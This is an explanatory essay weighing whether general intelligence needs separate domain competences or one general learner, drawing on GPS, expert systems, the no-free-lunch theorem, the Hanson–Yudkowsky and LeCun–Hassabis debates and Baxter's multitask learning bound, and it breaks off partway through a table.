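# Does general intelligence need separate competences for each domain, or one way of learning across all of them?

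## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence mostly use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to solve many kinds of problem in many settings, as people can. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, report this usage and find little agreement about what produces the ability. A machine may need a separate competence for each domain, or one way of learning, if it is good enough, may carry over from domain to domain. There might also be one learner that still has to study every subject, as a school pupil does. A domain here is a field of tasks that share subject matter and standards of success, such as mathematics, medicine or ethics. A competence is the ability to do a domain's tasks reliably, including tasks the learner has not met before.

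A hospital might want one system to do three jobs: the mathematics behind staffing and drug stocks, sorting waiting patients by urgency (triage), and giving decent advice to a brother and sister who are quarrelling at the front desk about which of them should take their mother in. Each job has a different standard of success. A calculation has a right answer, a triage decision can look right when it is made but wrong hours later, and advice about the quarrel can't be checked against any agreed answer.

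### Four ways to build it

The most obvious design is three models behind a router. A model here is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Each model is trained mainly for one domain, and the router is a small program that classifies each request and passes it to one of them. The models share no weights once they are running, so the hospital can replace the triage model without affecting the mathematics model. This design has difficulty with requests that belong to two domains. If the brother mentions that his mother has been confused since breakfast and that his sister refuses to bring her in, he is describing a quarrel and possibly an emergency, and the router would make a medical mistake by sending his request to the quarrel model.

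Alternatively, engineers can train one model on all the domains at once. They mix mathematics problems, triage records and advice on family disputes into one dataset, and adjust the same weights after every batch. This is joint training, and it produces a generalist, a single model for many domains. A generalist needs no router to classify incoming requests, but training it on family disputes also changes the weights it uses for mathematics. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of modular designs for language models, lists conflict between the knowledge of different domains as one possible drawback of a single undivided model.

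Engineers can also train three specialists and then turn them into one model. The cheap way to do this is merging, which is arithmetic on the weights with no further training. Start all three specialists from the same model, with weights $w_0$, and let training take them to $w_{math}$, $w_{triage}$ and $w_{quarrel}$. The merged model is then

$$w = w_0 + a(w_{math} - w_0) + b(w_{triage} - w_0) + c(w_{quarrel} - w_0)$$

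where $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much of each specialist's training goes in. With all three at one third, this is the plain average. Nothing guarantees that the changes fit together: if triage training pushed some weight up and quarrel training pushed it down, the sum partly cancels both. A more expensive way is on-policy distillation. A student model writes its own answers, the relevant specialist supplies the probability it would have given to each possible next word, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. The student therefore gets its corrections on the mistakes it actually makes.

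Finally, the hospital could install one model that does none of the jobs well at first and let it learn each by doing it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a training algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. It is easy to see how this would work for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. In triage, the result isn't known until hours later, and failed attempts could harm patients. For the quarrel, it isn't clear who would score the attempts. A model that keeps learning can also lose what it learned earlier, which *Configurable Foundation Models* treats as one of the main difficulties for systems that have to keep up with new tasks.

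### Three questions that people run together

Asking whether a broad system needs separate competences can mean asking whether the finished system is one model or many, whether its training is one process or many, or whether its ability is one thing or many. These questions need separate answers. The merged system, for example, has a single set of weights but took three training runs to make.

| Design | Finished system | Training in the three jobs |
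|---|---|---|
| Three models behind a router | Several models | Several runs |
| One model trained on everything at once | One model | One run |
| Three specialists combined | One model | Several runs, then a combining step |
| One model that learns on the job | One model | One run with no fixed end |

The table has no column for ability because none of the designs determines whether abilities are separate or shared. A jointly trained model might do its three jobs with three nearly separate sets of weights, which would make it one model with three abilities. And if engineers made the three models behind the router from copies of one earlier model, most of their skill might come from something they have in common.

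"One thing" is also ambiguous. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a statistical dimension called the general factor, or g. Serpico and Frixione separate that statistical fact, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that the brain contains a single general mechanism, which many neuroscientists reject. They cite a model by van der Maas and colleagues in which several distinct processes strengthen one another as a child develops, producing the correlations without a common cause. So if the hospital's system got better at all three jobs together, either one shared ability or three abilities that strengthen one another would explain it.

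### Stages of training, and transfer between tasks

Counting training runs is harder than it looks in the table, because language models normally go through two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large and mixed body of data, usually by guessing the next word of a text. In post-training, engineers teach it particular skills and conduct using examples, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning. The mathematics, triage and quarrel training in the hospital example would normally be post-training. So three "separately trained" specialists have usually had the same pretraining, and most of their abilities may come from it. Anyone who claims that separate training beats joint training, or the reverse, has to specify which stage they mean.

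Transfer is the effect of training on one kind of task on performance at another. If the engineers train a model to sort patients in the waiting room and it also gets better at sorting patients who telephone, that is near transfer, because the tasks are alike. If a month of mathematics made the model better at advising the brother and sister, that would be far transfer. If practice at soothing quarrels made it worse at triage, because it soothed patients it should have sent straight to a doctor, that would be negative transfer.

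Of the terms defined so far, transfer comes closest to a test of whether ability is one thing or many. Wide far transfer should appear if a system has one general way of learning, but not if it has separate competences. The test is rough because people judge the distance between tasks mostly by how the tasks look. Staffing calculations and triage look quite different, but both involve allocating scarce resources under uncertainty, and a model might improve at the two together for that reason alone.

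### What "modular" can mean

A module, in general, is a part of a mind or network that does one kind of work and can be damaged or changed largely without affecting the rest. Beyond that, definitions differ. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compares modularity to beauty in art, which everyone thinks is important and nobody can define. Three uses of the word matter for the hospital.

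The philosopher Jerry Fodor used "module" in a quite strict sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he listed nine marks of a mental module, among them speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter, and counted a system as modular if it had most of them to a fair degree. The most important mark is informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on information from the rest of the mind while it is working. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently turned arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought perception and language were modular in this sense, but that forming beliefs and deciding what to do were not.

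On Fodor's account, a person doing sums, ranking patients or advising siblings is mostly using thought that is *not* modular, so Fodor is an awkward source to cite for a separate ethics module. Later writers such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers extended modules to reasoning and planning, but they had to loosen the definition of a module.

Other people use "modular" for parts that form through learning. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued in *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994) that infants start with some biases of attention rather than ready-made modules, and that modules form gradually as the child develops. Something similar can happen in artificial networks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which small networks trained on several tasks developed some groups of neurons that were each active during only one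 task, though nobody had designed those groups. It is still unclear why such parts form. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) gives two possible explanations. Separation may keep simultaneous lessons from interfering with one another, or the final division may be an accident of the earliest steps of training.

When engineers call a system modular, they usually mean that someone designed and fitted its components, like the specialists behind the router. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes neural networks whose builders impose modules on the architecture from those whose builders only encourage modules to form. Some designs, such as *EMO* (2026), fall between the two. EMO is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. Its training rules encourage those sub-networks to specialise, but nobody specifies the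 domains.

The parts a system is designed with may not match the specialized parts it develops through learning. *Dynamics of specialization* varied the degree of physical separation within simple networks and found that only extreme separation produced parts with separate functions. The networks were tiny, so the result may not carry over to large models, but it is a reason not to assume that a component labelled "triage" does all of the triage, or only triage.

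### From the General Problem Solver to large pretrained models

The argument is nearly as old as the field. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. According to Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *GPS*, they hoped a single program could solve any problem, given a suitable description of the problem. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon, Computers and Automation, 1959) explains how GPS works. The program compares the current state with the desired one, picks the most important difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't yet apply the operation, it sets a new goal of making the operation applicable and uses the same procedure to reach it.

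Their everyday example is a father who has to get his son to nursery school. The difference between where his son is and where he needs to be is distance. A car reduces distance, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the father has to tell the shop he wants one, so he needs a telephone. GPS used the same procedure to prove theorems in symbolic logic and to attempt trigonometric identities such as (tan + cot) sin cos = 1, which took it 33 goals and subgoals.

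Newell, Shaw and Simon called their program, GPS, general because its problem-solving methods were separate from any subject matter. They also said plainly that the methods could do nothing alone. For each new subject, somebody had to specify the objects, the operations that applied to them and the differences that counted. This can be done for logic and trigonometry. It is much harder to list the differences between two siblings who are quarrelling and two who have made up, let alone the operations that reduce them. So GPS combined one general method with hand-written instructions for each subject, and writing them was a large part of the work.

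In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford argued that a program's success at hard problems comes primarily from specialist knowledge and only very secondarily from the generality of its reasoning method. He quoted a 1971 passage in which he, Bruce Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg wrote that expertise hardly transfers between specialties even in people, so a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. They based this claim on experience, not measurement, and it concerns expertise that people already have. A chess master might still learn algebra faster than most people.

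This view led to expert systems, which Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define as programs that apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to solving problems. Feigenbaum's example, PUFF, diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. His group went through 100 cases with one specialist and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as 55 if-then rules, using under 50 hours of the specialist's time. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly a match was defined. Agreeing with an expert doesn't guarantee that a diagnosis is right, and lung-function tests are a narrow domain even within medicine, but no general problem-solver of the time could do anything similar.

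PUFF also had a general part, the reasoning engine that ran its rules. Feigenbaum's engineers made it by taking MYCIN, an earlier program for infectious diseases, and removing everything it contained about infections. Using one engine with a new body of knowledge for each subject was close to what Newell, Shaw and Simon had built. The two camps disagreed mainly about whether the engine or the knowledge accounted for a program's success.

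Successful systems stayed narrow for a long time afterwards. Deep Blue, for example, beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" caught on around the turn of the century among researchers who disliked the narrowness of such projects, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

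Feigenbaum's choice was between a program rich in methods that covered many subjects and a program rich in knowledge that covered one. Large pretrained language models have since combined rich knowledge with coverage of many subjects, and nobody had to extract that knowledge from specialists one rule at a time. So Feigenbaum could be right that power comes from knowledge but wrong that a machine has to acquire it specialty by specialty. Engineers still add domain knowledge and particular skills in post-training, though, and much of the current disagreement is about whether they have to.

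## The case for separate competences

Feigenbaum could point out that no general program of his day was much use. Current language models are useful, so people who still favour separate competences now usually argue that broad ability is always a collection of narrow abilities, in people as much as in machines, and that engineers will get further by building those narrow abilities deliberately. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue this at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They report no experiments of their own, so their case depends on whether each step of the argument follows.

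### People as specialists

Proponents of separate competences think it is circular to cite people as proof that general intelligence can exist, since human abilities look general because they cover the tasks that humans care about. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but it is not hard to write a program that beats him, so he is good at chess only by the standards of humans, who are bad at it. Evolution fitted people for survival in a physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess has turned out to be much easier to automate.

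This is surely right as a claim about all possible tasks. It matters less for the hospital, whose three jobs all lie within the human range, and LeCun and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind have publicly disagreed about whether it makes human intelligence any less "general". Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that people adapt and specialise extremely well within the human range. The same person could have become a plumber or a doctor, which looks like one learner with several possible competences.

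Another argument is that resources are limited. A system with a fixed amount of energy can use it on a few tasks or spread it over many, and as the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each falls to zero. Goldfeder and colleagues find the same pattern in ecology, where a generalist organism has traits for several environments but never the best combination for any one of them. They also find it in markets, where firms that fall below the required standard disappear. They add that tasks inside one network can compete for its capacity. They conclude that engineers should build the strongest specialists they can and, where a job needs several, deliberately design how they coordinate.

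### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The mathematical support for all this is the "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues use against any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 version, which concerns search: averaged over all possible problems, every search method that never tries the same point twice does equally well. The version for learning is easier to work through. Take a finite set of inputs $X$ and a finite set of labels $Y$, and let $f$ be any assignment of labels to inputs. A learning rule $A$ sees the correct labels for some of the inputs (call these data $D_f$) and predicts the label of an input $x$ that it has not seen. Then, for every rule $A$,

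$$\frac{1}{|Y|^{|X|}}\sum_f \mathbf{1}[A(D_f)(x)=f(x)]=\frac{1}{|Y|}$$

The bracket equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the sum runs over every possible labelling. With two labels, every rule's prediction is right for exactly half of the labellings.

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of three patients, A, B and C, need a doctor at once. Each answer is yes or no, so there are eight possible combinations. A learner sees the answers for A and B and has to guess the answer for C, and two engineers have given it opposite rules for doing so.

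| A | B | C | Rule 1: C is like B | Rule 2: C is the opposite of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each rule is right about C in four of the eight labellings, and no rule can do better. Whatever labels the learner saw for A and B, two labellings remain possible, and they differ only at C. The rule has to give the same answer for both, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. More data doesn't help, since even a learner that had seen 999 of a thousand patients would still be guessing about the last one.

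There is reason to doubt that such a strong result applies to a hospital, where seeing patients plainly does help. The theorem gives every labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming that a coin toss decided each patient's condition. With different weights, the two rules no longer tie. For example, if "all yes" and "all no" each have a probability of one quarter, and the other six labellings share the remaining half equally, Rule 1 is right two thirds of the time and Rule 2 one third.

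Micah Goldblum and co-authors make this reply in general form, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. Most possible labellings have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than labellings. For a thousand patients, fewer than one labelling in a thousand has a program shorter than 990 bits. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over problems without patterns. Real problems tend to have patterns. A fairly short rule about breathing, bleeding and confusion, applied to the patients' records, would reproduce most of a triage nurse's decisions. Goldblum and co-authors argue that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns, and that this one bias is useful in many fields. In their experiments, network designs intended for images could compress data from unrelated subjects.

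The theorem also applies to specialists, so a protein-folding system does no better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption about its problems, as Goldfeder and colleagues say, but not that mathematics, triage and family quarrels need different assumptions. They might, and a specialist with a correct narrow assumption should learn from less data than a generalist with only a broad one. But the theorem doesn't establish how large that advantage is.

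### Sharing and competing for capacity

The energy argument has a similar gap. A fixed energy budget spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each, but the hospital has only three tasks, and they overlap. Suppose each task needs a common part that takes 10 units of energy to learn, such as understanding English, and a separate part that takes 1. Three specialists trained from nothing need 33 units, and one generalist needs 13. But specialists usually share their pretraining, in which case they also need only 13, so energy use alone doesn't settle much.

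Competition for capacity is a better argument, because it concerns what happens when tasks share weights. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure. But they also cite work that attributes negative transfer, where learning one task harms performance on another, to tasks that require conflicting changes to the weights or compete for the network's limited capacity. Their example is a single system that has to fold both proteins and laundry. They expect it to do worse on proteins than a specialist such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, unless it develops specialised parts of its own.

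With that "unless", Goldfeder and colleagues concede a good deal. They treat mixture-of-experts models as evidence for their side, arguing that these models get their breadth from internal specialisation. But a mixture of experts is still a single model, and engineers normally train it in a single run. If it counts as a success for specialisation, then specialisation requires only that different weights inside one model handle different parts of the work, and the hospital doesn't need to train or run three models. Many people who favour generalists would happily accept that kind of specialisation.

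### The bitter lesson and speed of adaptation

An obvious objection to specialists is the "bitter lesson", which the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in 2019: methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject, as expert systems such as PUFF do. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but say it doesn't undermine their view, because domain knowledge is different from domain specialisation. As computing power grows, engineers need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

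The distinction is sound and separates this position from Feigenbaum's. He wanted engineers to write down what the human specialist knows, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues want them to choose what the learner focuses on. Still, once a method needs no knowledge of proteins, engineers can apply it to triage or algebra with little extra work. The specialist systems then differ in their data and objectives, but they may all learn in the same way.

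Goldfeder and colleagues make part of this argument. In place of artificial general intelligence they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would judge it by how fast it learns new skills rather than by a checklist of skills, which they say would never end. They also say that specialising in many fields requires generic knowledge, and they recommend getting it through self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts of it from others. Language models are pretrained this way, but Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that predicting words is the best version of the method and prefer models that predict how the world will change.

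The system Goldfeder and colleagues want has a broad foundation and learns anything important quickly, which is closer to a general learner than their title suggests. The remaining disagreement is over whether the skills, once learned, should sit in one model or in several. They prefer several, and they think no single system will adapt as people do.

Speed of adaptation is also harder to measure than its proponents allow. They give no rule for deciding whether a system that learns triage from 200 records after a week of computing is faster than one that learns it from 200,000 records in an hour. Earlier training also affects the measurement, because a model that has read thousands of medical textbooks will pick up triage quickly partly by using knowledge it already had.

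### Hanson's many tools

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, the economist argued that most of the value in any toolkit lies in its many specific tools and rather little in its few general ones. He thought this was also true of what people learn at school and at work, and of the advantages that firms and nations have over one another, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be different. He suggested that people expect intelligence to be simple because they picture a mathematician like John von Neumann, whose brilliance looks as if it must come from a few superior abilities but might come from a hundred thousand small ones.

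Adding up the value of individual tools misses the fact that some tools make others possible. A hospital may get more value from its scanners, drug charts and rota software together than from its staff's ability to read, but nobody could have learned to use any of them without being able to read. A general tool that everyone already has will seem to have little value in Hanson's accounting, however much depends on it.

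Hanson had argued about this for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who expected a single project with a better general design to pull far ahead of everyone else. In October 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero gave them a concrete case to debate. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes how the program started with no human games or handcrafted features and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. It was also simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two, and played better without the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, who had put more weight on accumulated domain knowledge and on special-purpose components from many companies than on overall design.

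Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, powerful tool, like sorting algorithms or linear regression, which long ago gave computers superhuman performance at particular jobs. Engineers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and he expected that no small set of them would be enough for the whole economy. He thought that discovering another one was hardly evidence either way.

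Both of them had a point. AlphaGo Zero was strong evidence that a machine can do without expert knowledge of its domain. But it only played Go, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was not a general AI. It illustrates the distinction that Goldfeder and colleagues later drew, since it combined almost no domain knowledge with complete domain specialisation. It therefore counts against Feigenbaum's view much more than against the case for separate competences.

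Language models are a harder case for Hanson. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models. He said that a simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised algorithms without extra training for the task. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, those models covered many subjects. This is evidence against the idea that people must build the tools one at a time, but less clearly against the idea that intelligence *consists* of many tools, because a simple training procedure can still produce a network full of detailed, separate tricks.

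Hanson made a related point about brains in the 2019 interview. A program may spend 90 percent of its running time in 100 of its 100,000 lines. If the brain is like that, a simple repeated structure could take up most of its volume and still explain little of what it does. He said he would change his mind if there were evidence that a better overall design can make a system ten or a hundred times better than its rivals, or that human brains differ fundamentally from those of other primates.

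### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied a similar idea to how advanced AI might be organised, in a model he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded job, such as translation, and one service develops new services. In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole set of services, because together they can produce whatever capability they lack. One of his section headings reads "Broad capabilities are best built by composing well-focused competencies".

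Drexler held that a system can have wide knowledge of the world and still have a narrow task, and that engineers can train specialised modules on overlapping domains. In the case of the brother at the hospital's front desk, a service for family disputes that was also trained in some medicine could identify the mother's confusion as urgent and pass the case on.

But the service that develops new services has to deal with any subject. If the hospital asks for a system to plan discharges, something has to work out what the job involves, find suitable data and decide whether the result is good enough. So the need for general ability has moved from the individual services to the one that develops them. A defender can reply that development can also be split into steps, with one service to collect data, another to train the model and a third to test it. That seems plausible where success is easy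 to check. But if the new service is meant to advise quarrelling siblings, somebody still has to decide what the test should count as good advice.

Current practice offers a little support for both sides. According to *Modularity is the Bedrock of …* (2026), a review of modular design, engineers now use modules mainly to reuse large pretrained models across domains without extensive further training, and to build systems that handle several tasks and ideally keep learning new ones. The first use adds separate competences to a general model, so it is hardly evidence that general models are a mistake.

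### Evolved modules, and the problem of physics

The boldest version of the case comes from evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind by the problems that human ancestors had to solve. The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* quotes a passage from the field's literature that compares the mind to a "crowded zoo" of programs, each for a different problem, such as recognising faces, finding food, choosing a mate or watching for predators.

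In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, claimed that any program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes its owner stupid about others. He reasoned that brains are tiny compared with the world, so evolution selected shortcuts that discard nearly all the available information and keep what matters for one kind of problem. In his view, breadth comes from bundling many such programs, so that each handles problems that others miss. He drew the lesson for AI that there could be no master algorithm for general intelligence.

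This argument adds a mechanism to the no-free-lunch argument, and its "law" is too strong for the same reason. Counting works on sheep, coins and patients, and it doesn't seem to make anyone stupid about anything else. Shortcuts do work less well outside the conditions that made them useful, but some of those conditions are very common.

A more serious difficulty is that people can become good at physics, chemistry and computer programming, subjects far too new for evolution to have produced a module for each. A list of the problems our ancestors faced therefore can't fully explain human intelligence.

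Defenders of modules answer that each one handles a subtask, not a whole subject. A kitchen needs no lasagne machine, because a cook can make lasagne and hundreds of other dishes with an oven, a knife and a pan. A physicist might likewise combine older abilities for tracking objects, judging quantities, imagining space and using language. This is a good answer, and it also explains the general factor in test scores, which might seem to count against modules. Hanson pointed out that this factor would appear even if modules varied independently from person to person, because each task uses many of them. Suppose there are 100 equally important modules and each test draws on a random 50. Any two tests will share about 25 modules, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5 even without any general ability.

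A theory of separate competences must still explain what selects the right abilities for a problem that is new to the species, combines them and notices when the combination isn't working. Tooby recognised part of this problem. He wrote that a bundle of programs needs ways to decide when each should run and to translate between their different formats, and he recalled being halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, where his fear of falling conflicted with his need to reach safety. He thought natural selection had solved the problem over a very long time. But natural selection had no chance to shape how people combine modules for physics, so they must learn to do so within a lifetime, and whatever lets them learn this for physics apparently works for chemistry and law too.

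If modules do subtasks, their boundaries don't follow the boundaries between subjects. Judging how a situation will develop is useful in both triage and a family quarrel, and weighing quantities is useful in both triage and planning drug stocks. A mind made of such modules would be a poor model for the hospital's three specialists in mathematics, triage and quarrels, because most of its modules would belong to more than one specialist.

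## The case for one general learner

People can learn physics even though evolution never prepared them for it, and the same ability seems to work for chemistry and law. People who believe in a general learner think this ability is the important part of intelligence and that separate competences are mostly its products. The strong version of their view is that one learning process, given enough varied experience, will become competent in every domain.

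### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that he called the term "kind of a misnomer" in an earlier talk in Paris. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly because they don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves.

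Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he described brains and large AI models as approximations of Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He argued that such systems could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it impressive that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

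Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues later answered in print. They wrote that universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and Hassabis seems to use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task. They deny that people have either ability. They doubt that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, but argue that even if it is, its finite memory, time and attention restrict it to "a tiny sliver" of possible problems.

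A learner can master only a sliver of all possible rules. Suppose a triage nurse asks each patient 60 yes-or-no questions. There are 2<sup>60</sup> possible sets of answers, about a billion billion, and a completely arbitrary triage rule would need a separate decision for each. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* puts the number of connections in the brain at about 100 trillion, so each connection would have to store more than 10,000 decisions. Nobody could learn such a rule. No hospital would want it either, because it would almost certainly have no pattern.

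The comparison with Turing machines is also not enough to support Hassabis's claim. The computer that ran PUFF, the lung-disease program, was an approximate Turing machine too, and that didn't make it any more intelligent. A machine that can run any program can't necessarily find the right one from experience. Hassabis's claim is interesting only if it means that one architecture can learn to solve most of the problems people care about from a realistic amount of data. That could be true even if LeCun's claim is too, because LeCun's requires only that no finite system is good at all possible tasks.

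*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI risk, makes a bolder claim than Hassabis did. It argues that people can model any system, with pen and paper if necessary, that their remaining limits are only quantitative, and that a mind either has this ability or lacks it. Pen and paper add little, since a person working at one step a second would need about 30 billion years to do a billion billion steps.

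The same essay makes a better argument, that anyone living in a world too large to model in full has to summarise it, and can't know in advance what kind of summary the next subject will need. The rules for a thrown ball, for example, are very different from the rules for its particles. A mind limited to the kinds of summary it started with would eventually reach a subject it couldn't summarise. This is a good reason to want open-ended learning, but it doesn't show that the ability is all or nothing.

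The dispute was still open in 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* places Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, between the two camps. He said current models are strong at code and mathematics and their reasoning keeps getting more general. Hassabis would expect that, but programs can check many of the answers in code and mathematics, so deliberate training may explain some of the models' strength in those subjects.

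### Achievements nobody evolved for

Eliezer Yudkowsky bases his argument for general intelligence on a comparison of humans with other animals, not on Turing machines. Bees build hives by instinct and beavers build dams, but a person who has seen both can imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb inside to strengthen it. On his figures, people share 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large. Yet people worked out special relativity and sent probes into space, though natural selection never favored their ancestors for being good at relativity.

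Yudkowsky infers that tasks which look unrelated must share much of their underlying work, since it would otherwise be a strange coincidence that humans are better than other primates at so many of them. He thinks people tend to miss what tasks have in common. An ancient Greek would have seen captaining a ship and working at a forge as separate skills, although both require correcting movements as they happen and building long plans out of smaller, practised steps.

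He also answers arguments like LeCun's. Suppose someone picks a long random string and publishes only its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A trivial program with the string stored inside it can output the string, but no general mind can work it out. So perfect generality is impossible, but people still learn a far wider range of things than chimpanzees do.

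Breadth also helps when a plan crosses domains. Yudkowsky imagines a general AI that has to win a game of Go and considers telephoning its opponent in the middle of the night. It can come up with this idea only by combining knowledge of people, sleep and telephones. The hospital's front desk faces a similar problem, since a sensible plan for the confused mother depends on her illness, her children's quarrel and the number of free beds.

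The argument's weak point is that it rests on one species, humans, who differ from chimpanzees in more than their ability to learn. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* acknowledges that people had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they had civilisation. Much of what a physicist knows comes from other people, so language and teaching must explain part of the range of human abilities. A defender can reply that nobody could teach physics to a species unable to learn it. That seems right, but it doesn't show how many abilities learning physics takes. Yudkowsky himself refers only to "some set" of improvements and doesn't say how large it is.

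### The cortex and the rewired ferrets

All areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, may learn in the same way, with each area becoming visual or auditory because of the signals it receives. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this idea to Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a fairly uniform structure.

The best-known evidence comes from ferrets. In a 2000 Nature study, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the animals' visual pathways so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed the kind of edge detectors normally found in visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see. Similar evidence comes from blind people who navigate by clicking and listening for echoes. A 2011 brain-imaging study by Thaler and colleagues found that they process the echoes largely with visual cortex.

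Anatomists find the same cortical areas in the same places, doing the same jobs, in one brain after another. A general learner would produce this same map, even though it looks like inherited specialisation, because the optic nerve also arrives at the same place in every normal brain.

The ferret experiments have other limits. The rewired cortex produced poorer vision than normal visual cortex does, perhaps because the surgery was crude, or perhaps because auditory cortex is partly specialised for sound. Sight and hearing also both involve finding patterns in sensory signals, so success at swapping them is little evidence about domains such as mathematics or family advice. And since ferrets can't do physics, if their cortex is already a general learner, then a general-learning cortex is not enough to explain the human achievements that Yudkowsky started from.

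### Sutton's history of AI

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI instead of the brain. He attributes the success of general methods to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, computing becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it outperform the rest. Sutton recalls that chess researchers who had built programs around human understanding of the game were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov in 1997.

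Sutton's second lesson, which matters more for the question of separate competences, was that the contents of minds, such as ways of thinking about space or other agents, are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wanted engineers to build in only the methods that can discover such contents. So he expected one simple way of learning to produce much intricate, particular knowledge. Robin Hanson could accept the intricate knowledge, which resembles his hundred thousand small tools, but he and Sutton would disagree about whether people have to make the tools.

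Chess suits general methods better than the hospital would. A chess program can examine as many positions as its computer allows, because the rules determine what each move does. Cheaper chips don't produce more triage records, and no amount of computing can reveal how the brother and sister felt about the advice six months later.

### Baxter's arithmetic

*Learning Internal Representations* (Baxter, 1995) gives the most exact argument for learning many tasks together. In its model, all tasks share one representation, which turns the raw input into a more useful description. Each task also has its own output function, which turns that description into an answer. In handwriting recognition, for example, the representation might remove differences in position and slant, while one output function recognises the letter A and another recognises B.

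Baxter proved that the number of examples $m$ the learner needs for each task, if its results in training are to hold up on new examples, is at most of the order

$$m = O\left(a + \frac{b}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $a$ is the cost of learning what is particular to one task and $b$ is the cost of learning what they share. More exactly, $a$ depends on how many meaningfully different output functions the learner has to choose from, and $b$ on how many representations. Examples from every task help to identify the same representation, so the tasks split that cost between them. Each task still has to pay for its own output function.

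Suppose $a$ is 100, $b$ is 10,000 and the constant hidden by the $O$ is 1:

| Tasks | Examples per task, learned together | Total, learned together | Total, learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
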